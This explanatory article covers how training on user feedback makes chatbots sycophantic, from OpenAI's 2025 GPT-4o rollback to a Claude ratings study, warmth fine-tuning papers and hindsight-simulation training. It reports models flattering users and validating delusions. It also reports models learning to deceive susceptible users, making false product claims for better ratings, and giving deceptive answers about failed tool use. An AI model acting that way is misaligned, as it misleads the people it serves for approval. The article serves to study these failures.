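Overoptimization remained a risk even with annotators' judgments. For version 12, the reward model preferred the new replies on 70.7% of user prompts, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But in a live test, engagement among people who used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The team then set a ceiling of 65% and treated a higher figure as a warning. The team was optimizing for engagement throughout, so these results don't show whether the characters gave good advice.

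Nie and colleagues also found that changing the reward may not be enough to stop a habit. They hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the assistant was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The same tendency could explain the repeated goodbyes, since one unnecessary farewell makes another more likely. The team now cleans up the conversations used as training prompts as well as monitoring the reward.

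## Thumbs buttons in ChatGPT and Claude

A company learns as little about the outcome from a thumbs-up as from one of Meta's hearts, but thumbs buttons also let users complain. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after training it partly on thumbs ratings. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. A study of Claude in January 2026 found that users tended to give a thumbs-up to conversations that could mislead them, except when they had noticed the harm.

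### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company prepares each update by testing many small changes separately, merging them into one model and then evaluating the result. It trains with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior) and whether users like them.

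The April update changed how the model used feedback, newer data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI didn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that the company trained a reward model to predict whether users would give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Lambert also cites John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who writes a prompt also rates the reply. Someone who asks about their own business plan has a personal reason to want to hear that it is brilliant, which a hired rater lacks.

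The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples, some of which appear in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). ChatGPT told one user that a joke business selling excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. It praised the clarity of another user, who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

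On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week then, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### Why OpenAI launched it

Most of OpenAI's test results were good. The model did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and usage patterns with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

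Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it. The company gave good numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI had rewarded the model for getting better thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to help decide whether it had improved. If the training worked at all, those ratings should have improved whether or not the advice did. Usage patterns have a similar weakness, because people may come back to an assistant that flatters them.

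A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives a somewhat different account of the warnings. It reports that OpenAI's leaders had been getting puzzling emails since March from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the April version won its A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but managers released it anyway.

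OpenAI says instead that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. If the Times is right, the company had identified sycophancy as a problem before the launch. In both accounts, the company gave favorable data from users more weight than the testers' doubts.

The two sources also give different impressions of OpenAI's motives. Lambert blames an error in training and evaluation, and reports that the people who train model behavior at the leading labs aren't thinking about user retention. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT. Both could be true, since the people who choose which version to release may consider retention even if those who train the model don't.

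### How much the thumbs contributed

OpenAI knows that it added the thumbs reward, ran the tests, heard the testers' doubts and launched the model, but it is less sure why the model became sycophantic. Its "early assessment" is that each of the changes may have contributed. It "believes" that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect.

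The most direct test would be to train the same model again without the thumbs reward. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such an experiment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem the thumbs reward caused.

OpenAI put more of the blame on feedback in its less formal statements. In its first account, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, told Reddit users that giving too much weight to thumbs-up responses can produce flattery, and acknowledged this as a mistake.

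It is also unclear how new the practice was. The first account describes thumbs as one of the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models, as if this were routine, while the second calls the April reward an addition. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used thumbs this way before, even though it had collected them for a couple of years.

An added reward can weaken an existing one without replacing it. Suppose the primary reward is 0.2 higher for a frank reply than for a flattering one, while the thumbs reward is 0.6 higher for the flattering one. Training on the primary reward alone, with β = 0.1, multiplies the odds of the frank reply over the flattering one by about 7.4.

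If thumbs get 10% of the weight, the frank reply's advantage shrinks to 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the factor drops to about 3.3. At 25% the advantage disappears, and at higher weights training favors flattery. Even a small weight on thumbs could therefore noticeably increase the flattery users see.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has reported since

In its first account, OpenAI promised to change how it collects and uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In the second, it promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing.

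Long-term satisfaction would be a better signal than an immediate thumbs-up, because a user who lost $30,000 on a joke business would presumably be less satisfied a year later. But it still measures users' impressions, so it misses errors they never discover.

That August, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it had "changed how we use feedback" but didn't describe the change. It also said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, and that it cared more about whether users had done what they came for than about clicks or time spent. It still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits are hard to interpret, though. The researchers who studied LATAM Airlines treated a second call within a day as a sign that the first had failed.

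The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three days later, reports that OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

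Those are large improvements, and the second result comes from ordinary conversations. But if OpenAI used the same kind of score for training and testing, the model may partly have learned to avoid the types of flattery the scorer detects.

User preferences also remained part of GPT-5's training through its router, which decides which of several models should answer each message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on how often users prefer a response, when they switch models and whether answers are measurably correct. The router has less opportunity to learn flattery than a model that writes its own replies, because it only chooses between existing models.

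OpenAI also trained GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks it couldn't complete, such as web searches with a broken search tool, and rewarded it for admitting failure. In a test with broken browsing tools, the model gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the earlier model o3. The models differed in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole gap. The training rewards a kind of reply that users rate poorly, as Nahar and colleagues found with refusals.

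Many users disliked GPT-5's cooler manner. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* reports that after OpenAI withdrew its older models, the backlash was so strong that it announced GPT-4o's return just over 24 hours later. OpenAI then made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". In its announcement, which a user quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, it promised small touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. User feedback was again changing the assistant's manner, but this time OpenAI had a separate test for sycophancy.

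Commercial pressure continued. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's head declared a "Code Orange" over competition that October, and that OpenAI aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In the same month, OpenAI released an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

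By August 2026, OpenAI was also using complaints to test new models. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its system card for two updated models, describes a test built from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. An AI grader with web access checked the new models' answers to the same prompts. Error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's for the larger model, Sol, and 30% lower for the smaller one, Luna. Both models improved by similar amounts on a more general set of factual prompts, which matters because a test built from old models' failures may favor any new model.

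In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the previous model, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released Sol anyway. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments and would investigate the discrepancy.

This looks a little like April 2025, when good results from live use also outweighed a warning. The live results were more relevant this time because they measured undesirable responses rather than users' approval, and because OpenAI had designed the simulated conversations to be unusually difficult. The card has scores for emotional reliance but no section on sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether the improvement reported for GPT-5 has lasted.

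### Whether thumbs should be a reward

Some critics concluded that OpenAI should use thumbs ratings to evaluate models but never as a reward in training. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that the system learned to please the customer immediately when it should have learned to help. OpenAI says the signal is often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong".

Lambert partly agrees. People plainly click thumbs-down out of frustration, but it is harder to say who regularly clicks thumbs-up, or why. Training only on thumbs-downs is a possible compromise, but a justified refusal or an unwelcome correction can also frustrate people, and an assistant could avoid those thumbs-downs by agreeing with everyone.

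Keeping thumbs out of the reward wouldn't have solved the whole problem in April 2025, because thumbs were also part of the A/B test OpenAI relied on when it decided to launch. Choosing the version with the most approval is a mild form of optimization, similar to best-of-N sampling but with a few models instead of a few replies. The critics' rule would probably have produced a less flattering model, but OpenAI would still have trusted a test that favors flattery.

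The set of flagged errors in GPT-5.6 is a more promising use of complaints. Users point to answers that may be wrong, and a grader that can look up the facts decides whether the new model does better. But the set contains only errors that users noticed.

### What Claude's users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* looked at what happens to ratings when users don't notice. Its four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, took more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They had a language model look for three ways in which a conversation could harm a user's judgment:

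- **Beliefs:** Claude might confirm something false, such as a user's suspicion that colleagues are spying on them.
- **Values:** Claude might make a moral judgment for the user, for example by declaring that their partner is toxic.
- **Actions:** Claude might take over a personal decision, for example by writing a breakup message that the user sends unchanged.

Most of these conversations showed only the potential for harm, because transcripts seldom include what the user did next. In a few, the user's words suggested that harm had occurred. Some people said Claude had opened their eyes to a conspiracy. Others came back after sending a message and wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition.

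The researchers then calculated what share of the ratings in each group were thumbs-up and compared it with the share for all rated conversations.

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | Above average for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgment that wasn't really their own | Well below average |
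| Signs that the user had acted against their own values, often with regret | Well below average |

Ratings can correct an assistant's mistakes only when users notice the harm before they rate. Users who regretted a message knew something had gone wrong, and their ratings reflected it, but most users who had adopted a false belief still believed it, so they thought Claude had helped them discover the truth.

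The share of users who must notice a false reply for ratings to discourage it depends on how pleased the others are. Suppose 70% of all ratings are thumbs-up. When the assistant confirms a false belief, suppose 80% of users who don't notice before rating give a thumbs-up, compared with 10% of those who do. Approval of these replies drops below average only if more than one user in seven notices. If fewer do, training on the ratings would lead the assistant to confirm more false beliefs, even though some users had complained.

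The low ratings for regretted actions don't show that users usually rate bad advice poorly once they have acted on it. The researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected. Someone who sent a message Claude had written, lost a friend and never returned to the conversation would appear in the data only as a case of potential harm, perhaps with a thumbs-up.

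The case of value judgments probably rests on few examples. In a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the researchers found no sign that any user had adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own.

### How common these conversations are

In the random sample, Claude had severe potential to distort beliefs in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was present in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

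Anthropic found that sycophancy was similarly concentrated in certain topics when people asked Claude for personal guidance. In 2026 results that Willison quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A reward based on thumbs ratings could therefore make an assistant's personal advice worse while doing little damage to its coding.

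The share of rated conversations with potential for harm also grew over the year studied, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. Part of the reason may be that as models improve, fewer people leave ratings to report simple failures, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated conversations. If so, the ratings may increasingly come from the conversations where approval is least reliable.

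### A test of Anthropic's preference model

Companies don't usually train on raw thumbs ratings alone. The same study tested a *preference model*, Anthropic's term for a reward model, that the company had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations in which a user invited Claude to confirm a belief, judge someone or make a decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and another Claude model judged which supported the distortion.

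The researchers then used best-of-N sampling to see which replies the preference model scored highly. Selecting more strongly for its score barely changed the share of distorting replies. This is better than the thumbs data would suggest, perhaps because the preference model's training also covered honesty. However, training an assistant on a score that is neutral toward distortion won't remove the distortion.

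The test is awkward because its grader sometimes judged manner. In one example, a tired user with a report due asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other also recommends eating first but adds that the user knows their own situation best. The preference model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. If those scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, about 73% of raters would prefer the first.

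The grader counted the first reply as distorting, but the user had asked for a decision, and both replies gave nearly the same practical advice. The researchers acknowledge that their grader sometimes classified replies with identical advice differently because only one included a phrase such as "but you know best". It also classified some replies differently for no apparent reason. The neutral result may therefore be weak evidence of how the preference model would score advice that was actually wrong.

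### Limits of the Claude study

The thumbs data are observational. Nobody showed the same user a flattering and a frank reply and asked them to rate both, so the higher approval might come from something else about these conversations. The same pattern appeared within every subject area, so differences in topic don't seem to explain it.

Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so a user might give a thumbs-up for a useful explanation in a chat where Claude also confirmed a false suspicion. As with other thumbs data, the raters were self-selected.

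The researchers make a narrower argument that holds despite most of these objections. If users could easily see the potential for harm and disliked it, these conversations should have had lower approval than average, but they didn't.

### Training on simulated thumbs

The Claude study can't show what would happen if a company trained a model on such ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The models reliably learned to get positive feedback through manipulation and deception, even when only 2% of the users were susceptible. They learned to recognize those users from what they wrote and behaved normally with the rest.

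Williams and colleagues used language models to play the users, and they don't claim that the models' feedback represents the public's. They argue only that a small minority of real people might respond similarly. If so, checks like those OpenAI relied on in April 2025 could miss the problem entirely. An A/B test would show approval holding steady or rising, and expert testers, who are unlikely to be in that minority, might not notice anything wrong.

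## Training for warmth alone

Users give hearts and thumbs-ups to anything that pleases them, so these ratings can't show whether a warmer manner alone makes an assistant less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tried to isolate manner by changing only the tone of the training data. Their warm models made more errors, particularly when users were sad or stated a false belief. A rebuttal in October 2026 argued that the training data itself caused much of this kind of damage, although some of its results support the original finding.

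### The same replies in a warmer tone

The researchers took 3,667 replies from 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so the training involved no ratings or rewards.

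The researchers checked the rewriting by comparing 50 rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, a sample that small can't rule out changed content in as many as 6% of the replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

The original and warm versions of each model then answered the same questions in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

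| Test | What it covers | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as a user asking about a relative | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points after adjusting for differences between models and tests. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so this was a large increase, about 60% more errors on the average test.

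In one example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model answered that he killed himself in Berlin. The warm model replied that many people believe he escaped, and that declassified US documents support the idea.

The gap in error rates between the warm and original models depended on which personal details users included in their questions. When users said they were sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users expressed deference to the model, the gap shrank to 5.24 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

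The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. Both the warm and the original models made more errors, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher. The warm models were already about 7 points worse when the user stated no belief, so sycophancy, their extra tendency to agree with the user, accounts for roughly 4 points of the gap.

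The "10 to 30" point rise in the paper's abstract is hard to reconcile with these figures. The averages in the text run from 4.9 points for TriviaQA to 12.1 for questions that combine a false belief with an emotion, and the paper doesn't show how the higher range was calculated. That range probably describes particular combinations of model, test and context. The effect also seems to vary a lot by model, since a chart of the changes in accuracy has a scale of 25 points for Qwen-32b but only 6 for GPT-4o. The 7.43-point average is a better guide to the typical effect.

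### Ruling out other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the warm models had become less capable in general. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. The errors are therefore unlikely to come from a general loss of knowledge, reasoning or safeguards, at least in the larger models.

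Shorter replies explained only a small part of the warm models' extra mistakes. Their replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and longer replies tended to be more accurate. But adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The third control was "cold" fine-tuning. The researchers had the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and neutral style, then trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. The effect of this fine-tuning on accuracy therefore depends on the tone of the conversations.

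However, this control could hide damage from the training, because a direct style may itself improve accuracy, as the 13-point improvement suggests. The study didn't include a neutral comparison, which would train the models on the original replies.

Finally, the researchers instructed three models to be warm without fine-tuning them. Errors again tended to rise, though by less and not as consistently as with fine-tuning. The largest increases were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, both when users stated false beliefs.

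The study shows that an assistant can become less accurate as it becomes warmer even if nobody rates its replies. It doesn't show how much damage a rating form that favors warmth would do, because reinforcement learning can find other ways to please raters. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them.

### Training on the original replies

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) published the missing comparison six months later in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and made three versions: one with the original replies, one with every reply rewritten to be warm, and one where the tone depended on the subject, with warmth kept for emotional or personal conversations. They then trained three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, separately on each version.

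These are the average changes in the three models' scores, in percentage points:

| Test | Original replies | All replies warm | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

The models lost about as much accuracy when their tone wasn't changed. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to *distribution shift*, meaning the training data differed too much from the tests. The shared conversations often have many turns, while the tests are mostly single factual questions.

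This seriously challenges the Nature study but doesn't overturn it. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes a model), so their training could be expected to do more damage whatever the tone. They also tested only small models, which Ibrahim and colleagues suspected were the most easily damaged. The effect of warmth also varied between models, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, training on warm replies lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen by 4 points more than training on the original replies did, but lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 9 points less.

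The rebuttal provides even less evidence about sycophancy. On the test that Shi and colleagues chose, the three models gave the sycophantic answer about 95% of the time before any training, so training for warmth could raise that rate by at most about five percentage points.

Their own prompting experiments support the original finding. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B the warmth instructions from the Nature study, its accuracy fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. Distribution shift in the training data can't explain these drops, because prompting involves no training. But the same prompt raised the model's score on GSM8K from 39% to 65%, perhaps because detailed instructions helped it organize its reasoning.

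Shi and colleagues also ran a small experiment that is closer to training on ratings. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on emotional messages, with a reward based mainly on another model's scores for empathy. The scoring model also rated accuracy, but had no reference answer to check against. After 500 steps, Qwen's score for counseling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29%, its results on TruthfulQA stayed the same, and its results on MedQA rose by 2 points.

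Those results come from a single run with one small model, without a comparison run that used a neutral reward. Rewarding empathy may have caused the loss, but these results can't establish that.

### Attempts to keep both warmth and accuracy

If a mismatch between training data and tests causes much of the damage, better-matched data should reduce it. Shi and colleagues tested this with 4,803 examples drawn mostly from the same kinds of task as their tests. Even when every reply was warm, average scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA changed by no more than a point.

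Warmth still seemed to affect honesty. On MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes, the three warm models' scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. When the tone of the training data varied by subject, two models' scores fell by 8 and 6 points and the third's rose by 20. The varied data included examples of firmly correcting users, so the difference may come from practice at disagreeing as well as from less warmth. MASK also had only 125 questions.

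Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, paired disagreeable users with warm, calming replies. They found that small models trained on these exchanges resisted harmful requests better than models trained on generic warm replies.

Developers have reported mixed results. In late 2025 Anthropic tested whether its models would correct course partway through real conversations. The small Haiku 4.5 did so appropriately 37% of the time and the larger Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic linked these results to a trade-off between warmth and avoiding sycophancy. In 2026, after adding new training data on personal guidance, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and that sycophancy also fell in other subjects. These declines don't by themselves show that the replies stayed warm.

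Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight current models for sycophancy and coldness. A simulated user sent each model five messages, pushing for agreement or describing a personal difficulty. An AI judge then marked a reply as sycophantic if, for example, it gave in to pressure without new evidence. It marked a reply as cold if it ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices.

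The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with one that told the model to put accuracy first. For four models they also tried a prompt that asked for accuracy and proportionate warmth. These are the failure rates for two of them:

| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
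| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The combined prompt removed more than half of the sycophancy without making the models colder. Keeping the warmth still meant more sycophancy than under the accuracy prompt, by 5 to 18 points in all four models. The combined prompt's results also look somewhat better than they should, because Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules. Their test covers how models handle pressure and feelings, so it can't show whether the models would make fewer errors on medical or factual questions.

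How much harm warmth does also depends on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) assigned models more or less agreeable personalities and found that agreeableness generally increased sycophancy, but the size of the effect varied widely, and in some models it was absent or reversed.

### When manner is part of the service

In some services, a good manner helps produce a good outcome. A patient who feels judged may not mention heavy drinking, and a doctor who doesn't know about it may prescribe the wrong drug. Patients may also ignore correct advice if the doctor offends them.

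Research on human clinicians supports this view. In 2009 Kelly Haskard Zolnierek and Robin DiMatteo combined more than a hundred studies and found that patients whose doctors communicated poorly had a 19% higher risk of not following their treatment. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, because good communication also includes clear explanations. Most of the studies were also correlational.

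A 2008 trial led by Ted Kaptchuk varied the clinician's manner by randomly assigning 262 people with irritable bowel syndrome to a waiting list, to sham acupuncture from a businesslike practitioner, or to the same sham treatment from a warm and attentive one. After three weeks, 28% of those on the waiting list reported adequate relief, compared with 44% of the businesslike practitioner's patients and 62% of the warm practitioner's. Patients who liked their practitioner may have been more generous in reporting relief, but how patients feel is a large part of the outcome in irritable bowel syndrome.

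Some users value affirmation from AI too. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 10% of the discussions studied were positive about sycophancy or related behavior in ChatGPT, and one participant, speaking as a mental health professional, defended its affirming approach. These opinions are much weaker evidence of benefit than better treatment results would be.

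The clinical findings don't automatically apply to AI assistants. A warm doctor usually still knows the right treatment, while the warm models in the Nature study gave more wrong medical answers. A fair test would give patients a warm or a neutral assistant and record what symptoms they disclosed, whether the advice was correct and whether they followed it. Suppose a neutral assistant gives correct advice 90% of the time and 60% of patients follow it, so 54% of patients receive and follow correct advice. A warm assistant that is right only 82% of the time would do better if more than 66% of the patients who received correct advice followed it. But patients might also be more likely to follow its wrong advice, and the harm could outweigh the gain.

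## Showing raters the consequences before they rate

Someone who rates advice as soon as they get it has to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant's own words influence that guess. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a simple remedy by simulating what happens after the conversation and showing raters the result before they rate. They trained some assistants on *immediate ratings*, given when the conversation ends, and others on *hindsight ratings*, given after raters see the simulated consequences. The assistants trained on immediate ratings learned to make false claims that led customers to buy the wrong products. Those trained on hindsight ratings were much more truthful.

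### Foresight value and hindsight value

The paper's argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation. It writes zᴴ for the customer's state of mind after the conversation, s for the state of the world (such as whether a television really has 8K resolution) and θᴴ for what the customer wants. EU(s, zᴴ; θᴴ) is the utility the customer can expect from whatever they do next. Slightly simplified, the two values are:

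Foresight value: V→ = E[EU(s, zᴴ; θᴴ)], with s drawn from bᴴ(s | zᴴ)

Hindsight value: V← = E[EU(s, zᴴ; θᴴ)], with s drawn from Pᵂ(s | zᵂ)

E means the average. In the first formula, bᴴ is the customer's belief about the world. In the second, Pᵂ is the corresponding estimate from a simulator, which the paper calls a world model, and zᵂ is the information available to the simulator.

The conversation affects what the customer does in both formulas, because zᴴ appears inside EU. But in the first it also affects what the customer believes about the television, so an assistant can raise the foresight value by making the customer too optimistic. The assistant's words can't change the prediction of a simulator that isn't given the conversation.

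Showing raters simulated consequences can help even if the simulator is inaccurate. Suppose a customer needs an 8K television. Buying one is worth 1, buying any other kind is worth −1 and buying nothing is worth 0. The only television in the shop isn't 8K, but the assistant says it is, and the customer becomes 95% sure that it is. The foresight value of the purchase is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An honest answer would lead the customer to buy nothing, for a value of 0, so a customer who rates the assistant immediately would rate the lie higher.

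Now suppose the simulator's only information is that 30% of televisions at this price are 8K. Its estimate of the purchase's value is then 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, however persuasive the assistant is. This is well above the true value of −1, but low enough that hindsight ratings favor the honest answer over the lie.

A less accurate simulator could still reward lying. If it estimated that 60% of televisions at this price were 8K, it would value the purchase at 0.20 and favor the false claim. Even a simulator that estimated 30% would penalize the assistant for correctly recommending a set that *is* 8K. The assistant can't persuade a simulator to make a mistake, but training could teach the assistant to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. The rater still reads the conversation, so a pleasant manner can raise a hindsight rating too.

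Liang and colleagues proved a related result: if a rater sees N steps of consequences, the later consequences can change the comparison between two conversations by at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ). Here R is the difference between the best and worst possible reward at any step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 and R = 2, this limit is about 6.3 after 10 steps but only 0.09 after 50. The proof does not account for errors in the simulated consequences, so the case for using an imperfect simulator depends on the independence argument and on experiments.

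### Shopping with a hidden product table

Most of the experiments took place in a simulated online shop. Each customer chose among three products of the same type, such as televisions or laptops, and needed one particular feature. A table listed each product's price and eight features, with some features left unspecified. The assistant could see the whole table, but the customer could see at most the prices and had to ask the assistant about everything else.

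The researchers built two similar settings, one for restaurants and one for online courses. A diner might need a restaurant with fresh pasta, and a student might need a course with a certificate.

Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, played the customers. After each conversation, it bought one of the three products or nothing. To produce the training data, it compared two shops' assistants and picked the more satisfactory service. For immediate feedback, it based this choice only on the conversations. For *partial hindsight*, it was also told whether the product it had bought met the requirement, and for *oracle hindsight*, it received all the hidden information. Each setting had 10,000 training comparisons.

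Liang and colleagues scored each decision with a fixed rule. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid.

Suppose two televisions, at $800 and $1,000, have the 8K resolution a customer needs, and a third at $500 doesn't.

| What the assistant says | What the customer buys | What the customer believes when rating | Utility |
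|---|---|---|---|
| The $800 set is the cheapest with 8K | The $800 set | It is the cheapest suitable set | 1 |
| The $1,000 set has 8K (with no mention of the $800 set) | The $1,000 set | It is suitable | 0.8 |
| All three sets have 8K | The $500 set | It is suitable and $300 cheaper than the next one | −1 |

The false claim makes the customer happiest but leads to the worst purchase. In a very similar case from the experiment, a table listed two televisions with 8K resolution, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third at $1,010 whose resolution wasn't specified. The assistant trained on immediate ratings said the third also had 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained on hindsight ratings recommended the $1,438 television.

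The simulated customers also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and their form did ask about accuracy. A 5 meant "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information", and a 1 meant misleading or incorrect information. But a customer who can't see the table can't recognize a false claim about it. The raters who had three minutes to check a long story had a similar problem.

### What happened during training

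During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell, but both rose with hindsight ratings. These are the final results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1. PPO is the RLHF algorithm mentioned earlier, and DPO is an alternative that trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
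|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by Llama-2-7B itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

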